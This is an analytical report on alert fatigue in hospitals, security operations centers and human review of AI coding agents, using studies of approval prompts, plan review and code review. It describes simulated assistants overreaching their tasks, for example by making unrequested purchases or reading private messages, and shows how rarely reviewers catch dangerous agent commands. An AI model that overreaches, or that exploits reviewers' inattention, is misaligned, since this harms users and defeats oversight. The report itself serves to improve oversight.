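Predictive models can produce poor alerts too. Epic, a large supplier of medical records software, sold a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) evaluated it on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model flagged 33% of those stays (its recall) and 17% of the stays without sepsis (its false-positive rate), so 12% of the stays it flagged involved sepsis (its precision). These figures describe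 the older model. Epic released a revised version in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data.

### Trials that cut the number of alarms

Hospitals have tried to reduce alarms with wider limits, short delays before an alarm sounds, and settings adjusted to each patient. All three can lower the count, but that is only an improvement if staff still catch the emergencies.

Paine and colleagues found eight studies of such changes, two of them experiments. In a randomized trial in a surgical recovery unit, staff set the oxygen alarm to sound at 85% saturation instead of the usual 90%. Alarms fell by 61%, but significantly more patients had real episodes of low oxygen, which a count of alarms alone would not have shown. Some of the alarms between 85% and 90% may have prompted staff to take a small step, such as waking a drowsy patient, that kept the reading from falling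 further.

The researchers used data from the same trial to calculate that a 15-second delay would have cut alarms by a similar amount. The delay works because many low readings quickly return to normal on their own. In theory, it would also delay the detection of sudden, severe drops in oxygen.

Most of the other studies introduced several changes at once in a single hospital. One combined wider alarm limits and delays with monitoring of every patient on a ward, and reported fewer rescues and fewer transfers to intensive care. Another reported no missed cases of sudden deterioration. These results are encouraging, but such events are rare, so a hospital could easily see none for a while even after making its alarms less safe. Paine and colleagues considered the methods promising but unproven.

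Patient-specific settings make sense because, according to *Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms*, between 9% and 25% of patients on hospital wards produce most of the alarms. But staff often adjust the settings only slightly. In five adult intensive care units at one university hospital, they changed the heart rate limits for about half of the patients whose heart rate alarms had sounded, typically by five beats a minute or less, and the alarms didn't become less frequent.

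*Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* (Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues, 2018) tested patient-specific alarm settings on 30 nurses and nursing assistants in a simulator. One group got 18 alarms. The other got 11, because the researchers had removed seven that needed no action. The first group dealt with 69% of its alarms, compared with 87% in the second.

That improvement could come entirely from removing useless alarms from the total, without any gain in vigilance. Eight alarms were actionable in both conditions. If both groups dealt with all eight and about half of the rest, the first group would have dealt with roughly 70% of its alarms and the second with 86%. The same problem affects a result cited by Ancker and colleagues. Pharmacists overrode 93% of drug alerts before a hospital retired the irrelevant ones and 86% afterwards. Retiring half of the alerts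 would produce that change without anyone paying closer attention, if pharmacists had always overridden the retired ones.

Response time avoids this problem if researchers measure it on comparable alarms. At Harlem Hospital Center, staff cut alarms in a 20-bed critical care unit by over 70%, from 4.5 to 1.3 per patient per hour. *You rang?* (Medical Xpress, 2017) reports that response times had not improved four months later. The project was small and relied on 20-minute observation periods, so it might have missed a modest gain, but the result fits the larger video study's finding on recent exposure. Klopfenstein and colleagues say it is still unknown whether fewer non-actionable alarms, or more precise alarms, reduce fatigue.

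Making alarms easier to check may work better than removing them. In the simulation where nurses had been slow to reach actionable alarms, a smartwatch that let them check each alarm more easily cut the median response time from 8.1 to 3.3 minutes. Students in the simulated control room also checked alarms when checking was easy, even though most of the alarms were false.

### From the bedside to the approval prompt

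The 2017 video study suggests that skilled people can work with a precision of 0.4% and still react quickly to the alarms that matter, provided they have other information to identify which alarms those are. For an agent's reviewer, the equivalent would be a prompt that shows the kind of action, what it would affect and whether anyone can undo it. "Delete 48,000 files with no backup" could stand out in a long queue the way a lethal rhythm does, but an uncertainty score alone would not.

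Nurses also know their patients, an advantage many reviewers lack. They saw the child an hour ago and can tell from the corridor whether a parent is calm. A developer who supervises an agent on their own project has some of this knowledge. A reviewer who takes flags from hundreds of agents has almost none, and is more like the nurses in the simulation. This reviewer might do better with all the flags from one agent than with a random share of flags from all the agents.

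Hospital alarms also give nurses more than one chance to respond, because the monitor keeps sounding or sounds again if a patient's oxygen stays low. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* reports that two thirds of the unit's lower-priority oxygen alarms resolved before anyone silenced them, though staff may have helped some of those babies. If a nurse ignores half of all alarms, and a real emergency sets off four, the nurse misses the emergency about 6% of the time, assuming each decision is independent. A reviewer who approves half of an AI agent's harmful actions has a miss rate of 50%, because each command runs as soon as the reviewer approves it.

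Repeated prompts from an agent may make things worse, because five prompts about five folders look much like five copies of one reminder. A reviewer who has approved the first four may treat the last as a duplicate. The on-screen alerts are a closer match here than the bedside monitor, since one click dismisses an alert or an agent's prompt.

Delay also matters less for a paused agent than for a patient who is getting worse. An agent's reviewer mainly needs to make the right decision, but hospital researchers have measured how fast nurses arrive far more often than whether they then decide correctly.

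## What security operations centers show

A security operations center is a team that watches an organization's computers and networks for attacks. Its analysts spend all day deciding whether events are harmful or only look that way. Software compares logged activity, such as logins and network traffic, with detection rules and raises an alert when something matches, for example when one machine contacts hundreds of others within seconds.

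*Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) describes how centers usually handle alerts. First-line analysts see the most alerts, and they quickly check each one and either close it or escalate it. Second-line analysts investigate the few that are escalated, and can block traffic or deactivate an account. *‘Give Me Structure’* (Kersten, Mulders and colleagues, 2023) reports that first-line analysts are typically junior, and that in many centers they rely mainly on their own background knowledge rather than a set procedure.

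Suspicious activity usually continues while an alert waits in the queue, unlike an agent's action, which pauses when the agent flags it. An analyst who reaches the right answer three hours late may therefore still have failed.

### Four years of alerts at one center

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, studied the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research center at the University of Illinois with thousands of servers and more than 17,000 users. Its nine-person security team used a network monitor called Zeek, which raised 115.6 million alerts on 1,329 days between April 2018 and July 2022. Alerts averaged about 134,000 a day until August 2020 and just under 25,000 a day from December 2020, when the team had better rules and a system that automatically blocked the most obvious attackers.

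Yang and colleagues sorted the 14.4 million alerts from the later period by cause.

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True attack (compromised a system or caused damage) | 1,114 | 0.008% |
| Failed attack attempt | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |

Only one alert in 13,000 came from a true attack (reported as 0.01%). Most of the failed attempts were scans by outsiders looking for weak points in the network. Some of the benign triggers, which are correct alerts with an innocent explanation, came from scans that the center had hired a security company to run.

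Automatic blocking handled 45% of these alerts and left almost 13,800 a day. Checking each of those for five minutes would take 143 people working eight-hour days, so the nine staff can't have looked at most of them individually.

The detector's precision depends enormously on what counts as a correct alert.

| An alert is correct if it marks | Precision |
|---|---|
| A successful attack | 0.008% |
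| Any attack, including failed ones | at least 27% |
| Anything that its rule was written to match | at least 76% |

The last two figures are minimums because some of the unknown alerts probably belong in those categories too. For an agent, the equivalent of a failed attempt is a destructive command that a permissions error would have stopped. A team that counts flags on such commands as correct will report much higher precision than one that counts only flags that prevented damage.

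The figures come from one research center that deliberately keeps much of its network open to outside scientists, so both legitimate and malicious connections can arrive from anywhere. A company behind a strict firewall would see a different mix of connections. The figures also exclude alerts from software that monitors individual computers. Yang and colleagues didn't measure how often analysts wrongly dismissed an alert, so the reviewers' catch rate can't be calculated from their data.

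### Counting alerts or attacks

The 1,114 true alerts came from just three attacks, and nearly all of them from one.

| Attack | Related alerts | All alerts that day | Precision that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in through a database, then scanning of other networks | 1,101 | 17,839 | 6.2% |
| Use of an open port to flood another system with traffic | 12 | 17,946 | 0.07% |
| Cryptocurrency mining from an internal account | 1 | 24,921 | 0.004% |

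Without the database break-in, 13 of 14.4 million alerts would have been true, about one in 1.1 million. The widely quoted rate of 0.01% therefore mostly reflects how many alerts a single attacker triggered.

The figures for the same detector change again when attacks are counted instead of alerts. If analysts treated all alerts involving one network address as a single case, they would have about 1.87 million cases and roughly three attacks, or one attack in 620,000 cases. If they checked once a day whether an attack was under way, they would have found one on 3 days out of 578, or 0.5%.

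A burst of alerts can help analysts by making one machine stand out. The compromised database server set off 1,100 alerts in about four hours, while the average machine set off 0.14. Even so, the first alert came at 3:44 a.m. and an analyst didn't cut the server off until 7:11. By then the attacker had made more than 5,000 connections to other organizations' machines to try to guess passwords. The break-in itself, through a database account with no password, set off no alert, and all the alerts were for what the attacker did with the server afterwards.

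Over the full four years, the center recorded 11 true attacks. Network alerts led the team to seven, and account owners or other people and tools revealed the other four. Recall per attack was therefore 64%, although with only 11 attacks the 95% interval runs from 35% to 85%. The 64% may be an overestimate, because the 11 don't include attacks that nobody discovered. Most of the attackers that network alerts missed had logged in with stolen but valid accounts and then done something quiet, such as copying a few meeting notes, so the network monitor had little to match.

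### What analysts mean by "99% false positives"

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven centers. The number in the title comes from a remark by one lead analyst, not a measurement. The analyst said 99% of the center's alarms were false positives and staff had to look at them anyway. Survey respondents' estimates varied a lot. One said 1 in every 100 alerts they investigated was a real threat, and another said 50 in every 200.

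Several interviewees, when asked what a false positive was, separated alarms that were wrong from alarms that were right but useless. One said that the second kind, benign triggers, were very common. Another described a rule that looks for vulnerable versions of Java. The rule is correct every time it fires, but many companies already know they run old versions, so the center gets a flood of alerts. Other alerts come from crude rules. One customer sold furniture called a "drop table", and every sale set off a database attack alarm because "drop table" is also a database command.

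Analysts often cleared alerts using information that was unavailable to any detector. One team investigated heavy traffic from a customer to another company until it learned that the customer had just bought that company. Another didn't expect a customer's network to go silent on Fridays, when the customer's staff didn't work. A third spent time investigating a surge of unusual traffic from a new security tool. Nobody had told the analysts about the tool, or the networking team that sat next to them.

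Kokulu and colleagues had seemed to find the opposite three years earlier. Of the 18 analysts and managers they interviewed, 15 said false positives were not a major problem. Benign triggers explain part of the difference. If "false positive" means only a mistake by the detector, analysts can be satisfied with a detector whose alerts almost never lead anywhere. The 99% figure comes from counting every fruitless alert as a false positive. At the Illinois center, at least three quarters of alerts could be called correct under the narrower definition, but almost none under the broader one.

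The interviewees' most common complaint fits this explanation. Among those asked, 71% of analysts and 60% of managers said they couldn't see enough of the network and the devices on it. Analysts need much the same information to recognize a benign trigger.

But definitions can't explain everything. In Alahmadi and colleagues' survey, 14 of the 20 respondents agreed that monitoring tools often detect a security event when there isn't one, a statement that seems to be about the detector's mistakes. The two groups also differed, since more than half of the people Kokulu and colleagues interviewed were managers, who may see fewer alerts. People who don't regard false positives as a problem may still miss attacks because of them, since an analyst who wrongly closes an alert rarely finds out.

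Interviewees also had little trust in alerts that came without a reason. Some commercial tools hide their rules and supply only a one-sentence description, so analysts have to work out why the alert fired. They trusted alerts more when they had written the rule for that network themselves, or when several sources pointed to the same event. An alert with only an agent's uncertainty score would also lack a reason, because the reviewer could not tell from the score what was doubtful.

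### Twelve analysts, six alerts

Measuring how often analysts are right requires giving them alerts with known answers, since interviews can't show it. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) reports such a test, run at a European center in April 2025. Twelve full-time analysts had 30 minutes to judge six cases from their own center's past alerts, using their normal tools. For each case, they decided whether the alarm was true or false and wrote down why.

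They were right in 60 of 72 decisions (83%) but correctly explained only 22 of those 60. Some just repeated the alert's name or wrote that the traffic looked normal.

Four of the six alarms were false, so an analyst who answered "false" every time would have scored 67%, which makes the 83% less impressive. The results on the two true alarms are more informative. One alarm concerned a computer that was trying to contact an attacker's server, and the other a malicious script. Analysts recognized them as true in 19 of 24 decisions, got 4 wrong and skipped 1, which is a reviewer catch rate of 79%. The 95% interval is about 60% to 91%, but it should be wider because the 24 decisions concern only two alarms.

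Even those 24 decisions are hard to interpret. Security software had already blocked both threats, and one of the weakest performers justified an answer by writing that the action had been prevented, so it was fine. Some of the "misses" may have been judgments that no further action was needed. Another case may also have been scored wrongly. Moosmann and colleagues list an alert about a routine Windows connectivity check as a false alarm but call it a true one in a footnote, because that machine should never have produced such traffic. If the footnote is right, analysts caught 22 of 36, or 61%.

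The catch rate could well be lower in ordinary work, because a third of the alarms in the exercise were true and the analysts knew they were in a study. The radiologists, too, missed more cancers in the clinic than in the laboratory. Time pressure, however, may have lowered the catch rate in the exercise, since most participants said that five minutes per alert was too little, though the Illinois team had even less.

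A single conclusive record helped analysts most. All 12 cleared an alarm set off by a scheduled security scan, and eight explained it correctly, because the center's equipment database identified the machine as a scanner. Eleven analysts also cleared a harmless alarm about developers' traffic, but only one could explain that a firewall rule allowed that traffic for developers. Similar-looking traffic from a machine without permission might have fooled the other ten.

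Participants complained afterwards of missing information, although the logs and the equipment database contained nearly everything they had asked for. Moosmann and colleagues concluded that analysts struggled to find and sort this information in time. These analysts had to gather it from several places, unlike the people in the simulated control room, who checked most of their alarms when one click brought up the answer.

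A fixed routine might help with that. Kersten and colleagues worked with senior analysts to write down four things to establish about an alert:

- whether it is relevant to the organization at all
- whether related alerts have sounded
- what the affected machine normally does
- whether there is any sign that an attack succeeded

They then tested ten first-line analysts on 200 alerts with known answers, some of them from attacks the researchers had staged. Analysts who followed the routine were 2.5 times as likely to judge an alert correctly as those who didn't. If that were a ratio of probabilities, analysts who didn't follow it would have been right at most 40% of the time, so it is more likely a ratio of odds. An odds ratio of 2.5 could mean, for example, that accuracy rose from 70% to 85%. The sample was small, and all the analysts came from one center.

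### The alarm at Target

In 2013 attackers broke into the network of Target, an American retail chain, and installed software to steal customers' credit card data. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that Target had bought a $1.6 million detection tool some months earlier, and that the tool correctly raised an alarm. Staff at the company's security center in Bangalore noticed the alarm and escalated it to the center in Minneapolis, where staff took no action.

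Little evidence supports the common use of this case as a lesson in alarm fatigue. Alahmadi and colleagues say only that the security team might have been skeptical of the alarm, and Kokulu and colleagues say the reasons for the inaction are unknown. Too many false alarms could explain it, but so could a misunderstanding between the two centers or an analyst who looked into the alarm and misjudged it.

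The alert in this case had to pass through several people, and such an alert leads to action only if all of them pass it on. If their mistakes are independent, their catch rates multiply, so two reviewers who each recognize 80% of true alerts will together act on 64%. If either reviewer could block an agent's action alone, the same two people would stop 96% of the harmful actions they both saw.

False alarms may also have hurt Target by reducing trust in its security tool, apart from any effect on attention. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but staff had turned that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues say this is common because centers have seen so many false positives that they don't trust a tool to act when a mistake could interrupt the business. The same thing could happen with agents. A company whose flags are nearly all false will be tempted to let flagged actions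 run and review them afterwards, which is too late if the action is a deletion.

### Complaints and measurements

Research on alert fatigue in security centers relies mostly on what people say about it. Moosmann and colleagues searched for earlier work in which analysts had to explain their decisions, and identified 55 papers that reported user studies. Of these, 34 used interviews and only seven included a field exercise. Some of the 55 didn't involve security centers.

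Studies of software that sorts alerts for analysts are no better on this point. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 such studies from 2015 to 2026 and graded each by how realistic its test was. Only a few had evidence from a working center. Most of the rest used public test data or simulations, which can show that a program sorts alerts well but not whether analysts then miss fewer attacks.

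The survey defines the relevant measure as the drop in an analyst's accuracy between the start of a shift and some later time, but its evidence that such a drop occurs comes from the interviews by Alahmadi and colleagues and reports from practitioners. When true alerts are this rare, an analyst could also miss attacks and still have high overall accuracy, so researchers would need to plant known attacks in the queue and count how many of them analysts catch.

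Good evidence shows that precision in security operations centers can be extremely low, and plenty of testimony suggests that analysts find this wearing. Direct measurements of missed alerts come from a few exercises with about a dozen analysts or fewer. Neither Moosmann and colleagues nor Kersten and colleagues varied the share of true alerts, so their results don't show how much more analysts would miss if precision fell from 10% to 0.1%. Laboratory experiments on rare targets remain the better guide to that effect.

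### An agent's unusual but authorized action

Suppose a developer asks an agent to delete last year's test databases. One has a name that looks like a live database's, so the agent is unsure and the system flags the deletion. The developer does want that database gone. The flag is a benign trigger because the uncertainty was real and the action was unusual, but the developer had the right to decide and had already approved it.

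The uncertainty score was right, so improving it wouldn't remove this flag. The reviewer needs to know what the developer asked for and whether anyone still uses the database. A central review team often won't know this, much like the outsourced security centers in Kokulu and colleagues' interviews. Two managers at these centers rated their own grasp of events as poor because they couldn't see enough of their clients' networks.

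Such knowledge often isn't recorded. When Yang and colleagues looked for the most persistent attacker on the Illinois network, they found an address that had made attempts on 573 separate days. It belonged to a test scanner that a member of the security team had set up without documenting it. They also had to investigate 384 internal machines that had set off scanning alerts, and some turned out to be legitimate scanners run by other departments. This context is easier to find for AI agents, because the user's instructions are normally in the same session as the flagged action, and a system can show the two side by side. The session won't include a permission that the user gave a colleague in person, however.

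Context about authorization is safe to rely on only if it is specific. In the profile deletion, the user had asked for a backup, and the agent was allowed to delete files in that account. A rule that cleared every deletion by an authorized agent would have cleared this one. Security centers have the same problem with stolen accounts, which attackers used in 7 of the 11 true attacks at Illinois. The login was valid, but the person using it wasn't the account's owner. When an agent tries to delete a folder, the reviewer has to confirm that the user approved deleting that particular folder.

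Removing benign triggers can also raise precision only by a limited amount. Removing every one that Yang and colleagues identified would have halved the number of alerts, but only one in 6,600 of the remaining alerts would have been a true attack, up from one in 13,000. The reviewer in the earlier example gets 1,009 flags a day, 9 of them true. If context about authorization cleared half of the false flags, precision would rise from 0.9% to 1.8%. To reach 10%, it would have to clear 919 of the 1,000 false flags.

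## How people review coding agents' actions

Developers who review a coding agent's actions usually have the context that security analysts lack, because they gave the agent its task. But when 1,053 people each encountered one dangerous command during an ordinary coding session, most approved it.

### One dangerous command in an ordinary session

Anthropic published this experiment in August 2026, a week before it began making auto mode the default on several Claude Code plans. A research vendor hired the testers for a coding study in a special test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

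The testers rejected the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, a catch rate of 13.6% (95% interval 12% to 16%). Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers were in the late group, but even a group of only 100 with a true catch rate of 17% would almost never show a rate of 5% by chance.

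Long sessions explain only a few of the misses, though. If every tester had done as well as those early in a session, they would have caught about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143, and still approved 874. Anthropic's testers started out below 20% reliability, a level that Turan's simulated reviewer never falls below. Some testers may have brought habits from using agents elsewhere, so those early in a session weren't necessarily new to permission prompts.

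The decline during the session may have happened because testers became tired, got used to clicking "approve", or hurried to finish. They may also have reasonably concluded, after seeing many harmless prompts, that the next one was unlikely to be dangerous. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate the chance of something that hasn't happened yet, puts the probability that the next prompt is dangerous at 1 in 12 after ten harmless prompts and 1 in 52 after fifty. Someone who reasoned like this would pay less attention as the session went on, which is the cry-wolf effect.

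Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the command's position. If it didn't, people who click through prompts quickly may have been more likely to reach the fiftieth one. The experiment also didn't vary precision independently of session length, so it can't show how much of the decline came from seeing so few dangerous prompts.

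### How far the result applies to other reviewers

Testers had less reason to be careful than developers at work, since nothing of their own was at risk. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners about permission requests, and 82% said they were more likely to approve one in a controlled or isolated environment. A tester may have approved a deletion in the vendor's environment for the same reason.

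However, higher stakes don't reliably make people more careful. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The 65 who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving actions without close review more often than the others, for six of seven types of action. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved at least one type of action this way, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. These are self-reports, but they don't support the idea that the testers were careless only because the work wasn't theirs.

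Another difference is that nobody told the testers to look for dangerous commands. The radiologists, who knew their job was to find cancer, missed 30% of the planted cancers, while the testers missed 86% of the planted commands. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the size of the gap suggests that many testers weren't searching at all. They were more like developers trying to finish a task than reviewers assigned to stop harmful actions. A company that appoints reviewers and tells them what to look for might get a much higher catch rate.

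Anthropic was also arguing for its own product. Its post doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. Anthropic calls the participants "paid professional testers" in the post but "paid developers" in a chart caption, so their experience is unclear. In its earlier article on auto mode, Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. The experiment therefore measures how people ordinarily respond to prompts, rather than how well they could review if they tried.

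The prompts were also blanket prompts, and people might take a selective flag more seriously.

Anthropic doesn't say how often the testers rejected *harmless* commands. If they rejected 3% of them, as Claude Code's users do, then they rejected dangerous commands more than four times as often and must have been distinguishing the two to some extent, though by the fiftieth prompt they would hardly have been doing so. If they rejected 13% of harmless commands too, they weren't distinguishing the two even on average.

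### What approval rates and settings reveal

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in an earlier article. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users approve prompts without reading them, but careful users would also approve nearly all prompts if nearly all the proposed actions were safe.

Suppose 1 prompt in 1,000 is for a dangerous command, and users reject 2.9% of the harmless ones for other reasons, such as wanting the agent to use a different tool. They would approve 97.0% of all prompts if they caught every dangerous command, and 97.1% if they caught only 13.6% of them. The overall approval rate is therefore almost useless for estimating how many dangerous commands users catch. The rise from 93% to 97% is also ambiguous, since users may have become less careful or the agent may have started proposing better commands.

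Users' settings are more informative because they show when people have decided not to review actions. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule, which lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. Some rules are narrow and might cover only a code formatter. Others allow any Python program, which is nearly the same as allowing every command because a Python program can do almost anything.

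Anthropic reports that 5% allow every shell command outright and another 43% have rules of the Python kind, but it is unclear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with allow-rules. If they are percentages of all users, nearly half of users have in effect switched off prompts for shell commands; otherwise, about a quarter have. In addition, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks off.

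These choices reduce the share of dangerous actions that anyone reviews. If such actions are equally common in all sessions, and users in the 75% of sessions with prompts review as well as the testers did, people stop only about 10% of them. Broad allow-rules would lower that figure further. The harm may be smaller than this implies, because some people switch prompts off only inside a sandbox.

Problem reports also suggest that missing review causes more problems than poor review. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about agents' handling of files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed actions to run without prompts. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do to the files (a few reports involved both problems). For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script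 could contain any instructions, so a reviewer would need to open it to see what it does.

Some evidence suggests that people approve harmful actions in their real work. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those that went through manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. A language model graded the harm. The figure isn't a rate for ordinary use, because the sample included only flagged sessions. It also leaves out harmful actions that users rejected, so it can't be used to calculate how often reviewers catch harmful actions.

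### Why users reject more plans

Claude Code can show the user a plan for approval, and users reject 39% of plans, so they evidently read at least some of them. One possible reason for the difference between plans and permission prompts is that a task may have a single plan but dozens of prompts. Another is that a plan explains in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, often soon after the user has described the task, while a prompt may show one long command in the middle of other work.

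Many rejected plans probably weren't dangerous. Wu and colleagues asked developers why they step in while an agent is working.

| Reason for stepping in | Developers who gave it |
|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction | 65% |
| It chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach | 54% |
| It changed more than they had asked for | 51% |
| It was about to modify files it shouldn't touch | 35% |
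| It was about to run a risky or destructive command | 34% |

A plan can reveal the three most common reasons for rejection. A developer who rejects a plan to rewrite a whole module may want a smaller change. Rejecting a plan before the agent starts also wastes little work, whereas rejecting a command can interrupt a half-finished task. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out the whole approach.

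People may also read plans more carefully because they often find something to change. If every rejection was justified, about 40% of plans had a problem, compared with about 3% of permission prompts, and the share of prompts is much lower if only dangerous actions count. This explanation fits the laboratory finding that people detect common targets better than rare ones. But plans and prompts differ in so many other ways that the usage data can't show how much the frequency of problems matters.

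Plan review could miss dangerous commands even if people reject many plans. In the profile deletion, the plan could have said "remove the misplaced backup", and a sensible user might have approved it because the mistaken path appeared only in the command. Approving a plan may also make people less careful later. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. Researchers could test plan review by planting the same dangerous step in a plan for some people and in a permission prompt for others.

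### An experiment with more precise prompts

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds spent about 11 minutes supervising a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

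One group had to approve or reject every action. A second group saw only the 10 actions a language model had picked out, which included all 7 cases of overreach. A third group wrote rules beforehand for spending, sending, deleting and accessing private information. For each category, they could allow the assistant to act, forbid it, or have it ask them each time.

| | Prompts per person | Prompts that were overreach | Overreach prompts rejected | All overreach stopped |
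|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18 | 39% | 60% | 60% |
| Model screens first | 10 | 70% | 54% | 54% |
| User-written rules | 10.9 | 52% | 33% | 40% |

Screening raised precision from 39% to 70% and removed almost half of the prompts, but people didn't catch more of the overreach. The difference in catch rates, 60% versus 54%, could easily be chance. People in the screened group spent about 12 seconds on each prompt instead of 8, but the model had already removed the easier decisions.

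This is weak evidence against the idea that more precise prompts improve review. Even the unscreened group rejected about 27% of its prompts, so screening may have had no cry-wolf effect to remove. The experiment also can't show what would happen if precision rose from 0.9% to 10%, because Yan designed it to compare complete permission systems rather than levels of precision.

The third group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules and approved two thirds of the overreach it was asked about. It stopped 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action (95% interval 8 to 32). Part of the high approval rate may be a selection effect, because participants who strongly objected to a category could forbid it and never see a prompt. But some participants did change their minds, and they approved 24 of the 56 overreaching actions that they had said beforehand the assistant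 should never take.

An assistant can overreach without doing harm. In the group asked to approve each action, 88% of people let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many users would welcome. Only 35% let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, so people rejected that deletion far more often than Anthropic's testers rejected dangerous commands. Any of several differences could explain this: people were told in plain language what the assistant would delete, the session was short, supervising the assistant was the whole task, and a higher share of the prompts was worth rejecting.

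### Finding mistakes in an agent's code

People also miss agents' mistakes when they have time to inspect and test the work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each and a coding agent to write the code. The code was correct in two tasks, failed an automated check in two, and passed the check despite a defect in the other two. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions.

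They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 they missed (79%), they rated their confidence in the final code at 4 or 5 out of 5. A system that requested a second opinion only when reviewers said they were unsure would therefore have let most of these mistakes through. The time they took was more informative, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, although part of that difference may be the time needed to make the fix.

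Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first three tasks and, after seeing their results, 51% in the next three. The feedback may have helped, though practice with the software could also explain some of the improvement. People who approve an agent's actions seldom get such feedback.

Another result suggests that a visible failure makes people alert only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible one, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, though those 11 cases came from only six people. When the silent defect came before the visible one in the same set of three tasks, participants fixed 39%. If the extra alertness had simply worn off, the rate after a correct task should have returned to about 39%, not fallen far below it. The study tested code review, so it is only indirect evidence about permission prompts.

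Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions carefully. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% did so, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who inspected diffs, which show what changed in each file, were less likely to approve destructive commands and three other sensitive types of action without close review.

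### Explanations for declining oversight

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% of developers said they read permission requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default (people could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely. If that is accurate, dangerous commands should get more attention than the overall approval rate implies. Anthropic's result gives some reason to doubt what developers reported, though the two studies involved different people.

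Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that groups of agents may overwhelm human oversight by producing work faster than people can intervene. Mitchell and colleagues (2026) describe several ways people become worse supervisors. Users have to watch the agent while pursuing their own goals, face more output than they can read, tend to accept automated suggestions even when these are wrong, and lose skills they stop practicing.

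Both publications draw on earlier research rather than new experiments with reviewers, and the evidence from people using agents is uneven. Anthropic's testers got worse as prompts accumulated, which could reflect saturation, but they may also have learned that prompts are usually harmless. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programming skill mattered, with beginners fixing 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, although the groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference, so the study doesn't show that using agents erodes skills. Testing that would require following the same developers for months.

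## How many flags to escalate, and at what precision

Every flag costs some of a reviewer's time, and every harmful action the reviewer rejects saves whatever it would have destroyed. For a reviewer who is always equally attentive, comparing the two shows how precise flags need to be. Let *P* be precision, *C* the reviewer catch rate, *L* the loss from one harmful action and *k* the cost of one review. Reviewing a flag prevents an average loss of *P* × *C* × *L*, so it pays when

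**P × C × L > k, or P > k ÷ (C × L)**

The precision at which the two sides are equal is the break-even precision. Suppose a review costs $5, a harmful action would cost $10,000, and the reviewer catches half of the harmful actions. Break-even precision is then 5 ÷ 5,000, or 0.1%. A thousand reviews cost $5,000 and include one harmful action, which the reviewer has an even chance of stopping. (With a reviewer who catches everything, this becomes the rule DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju derived for when an agent should ask.)

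| Loss from one harmful action | Break-even precision if the reviewer catches 50% | Break-even precision if the reviewer catches 5% |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 10% | 100% |
| $1,000 | 1% | 10% |
| $10,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| $100,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% |

Reviewers also reject some harmless actions, which raises the break-even point slightly. If a reviewer rejects 20% of them and each wrong rejection costs $10 in delay, the average review costs about $2 more, and the break-even point rises from 0.1% to 0.14%.

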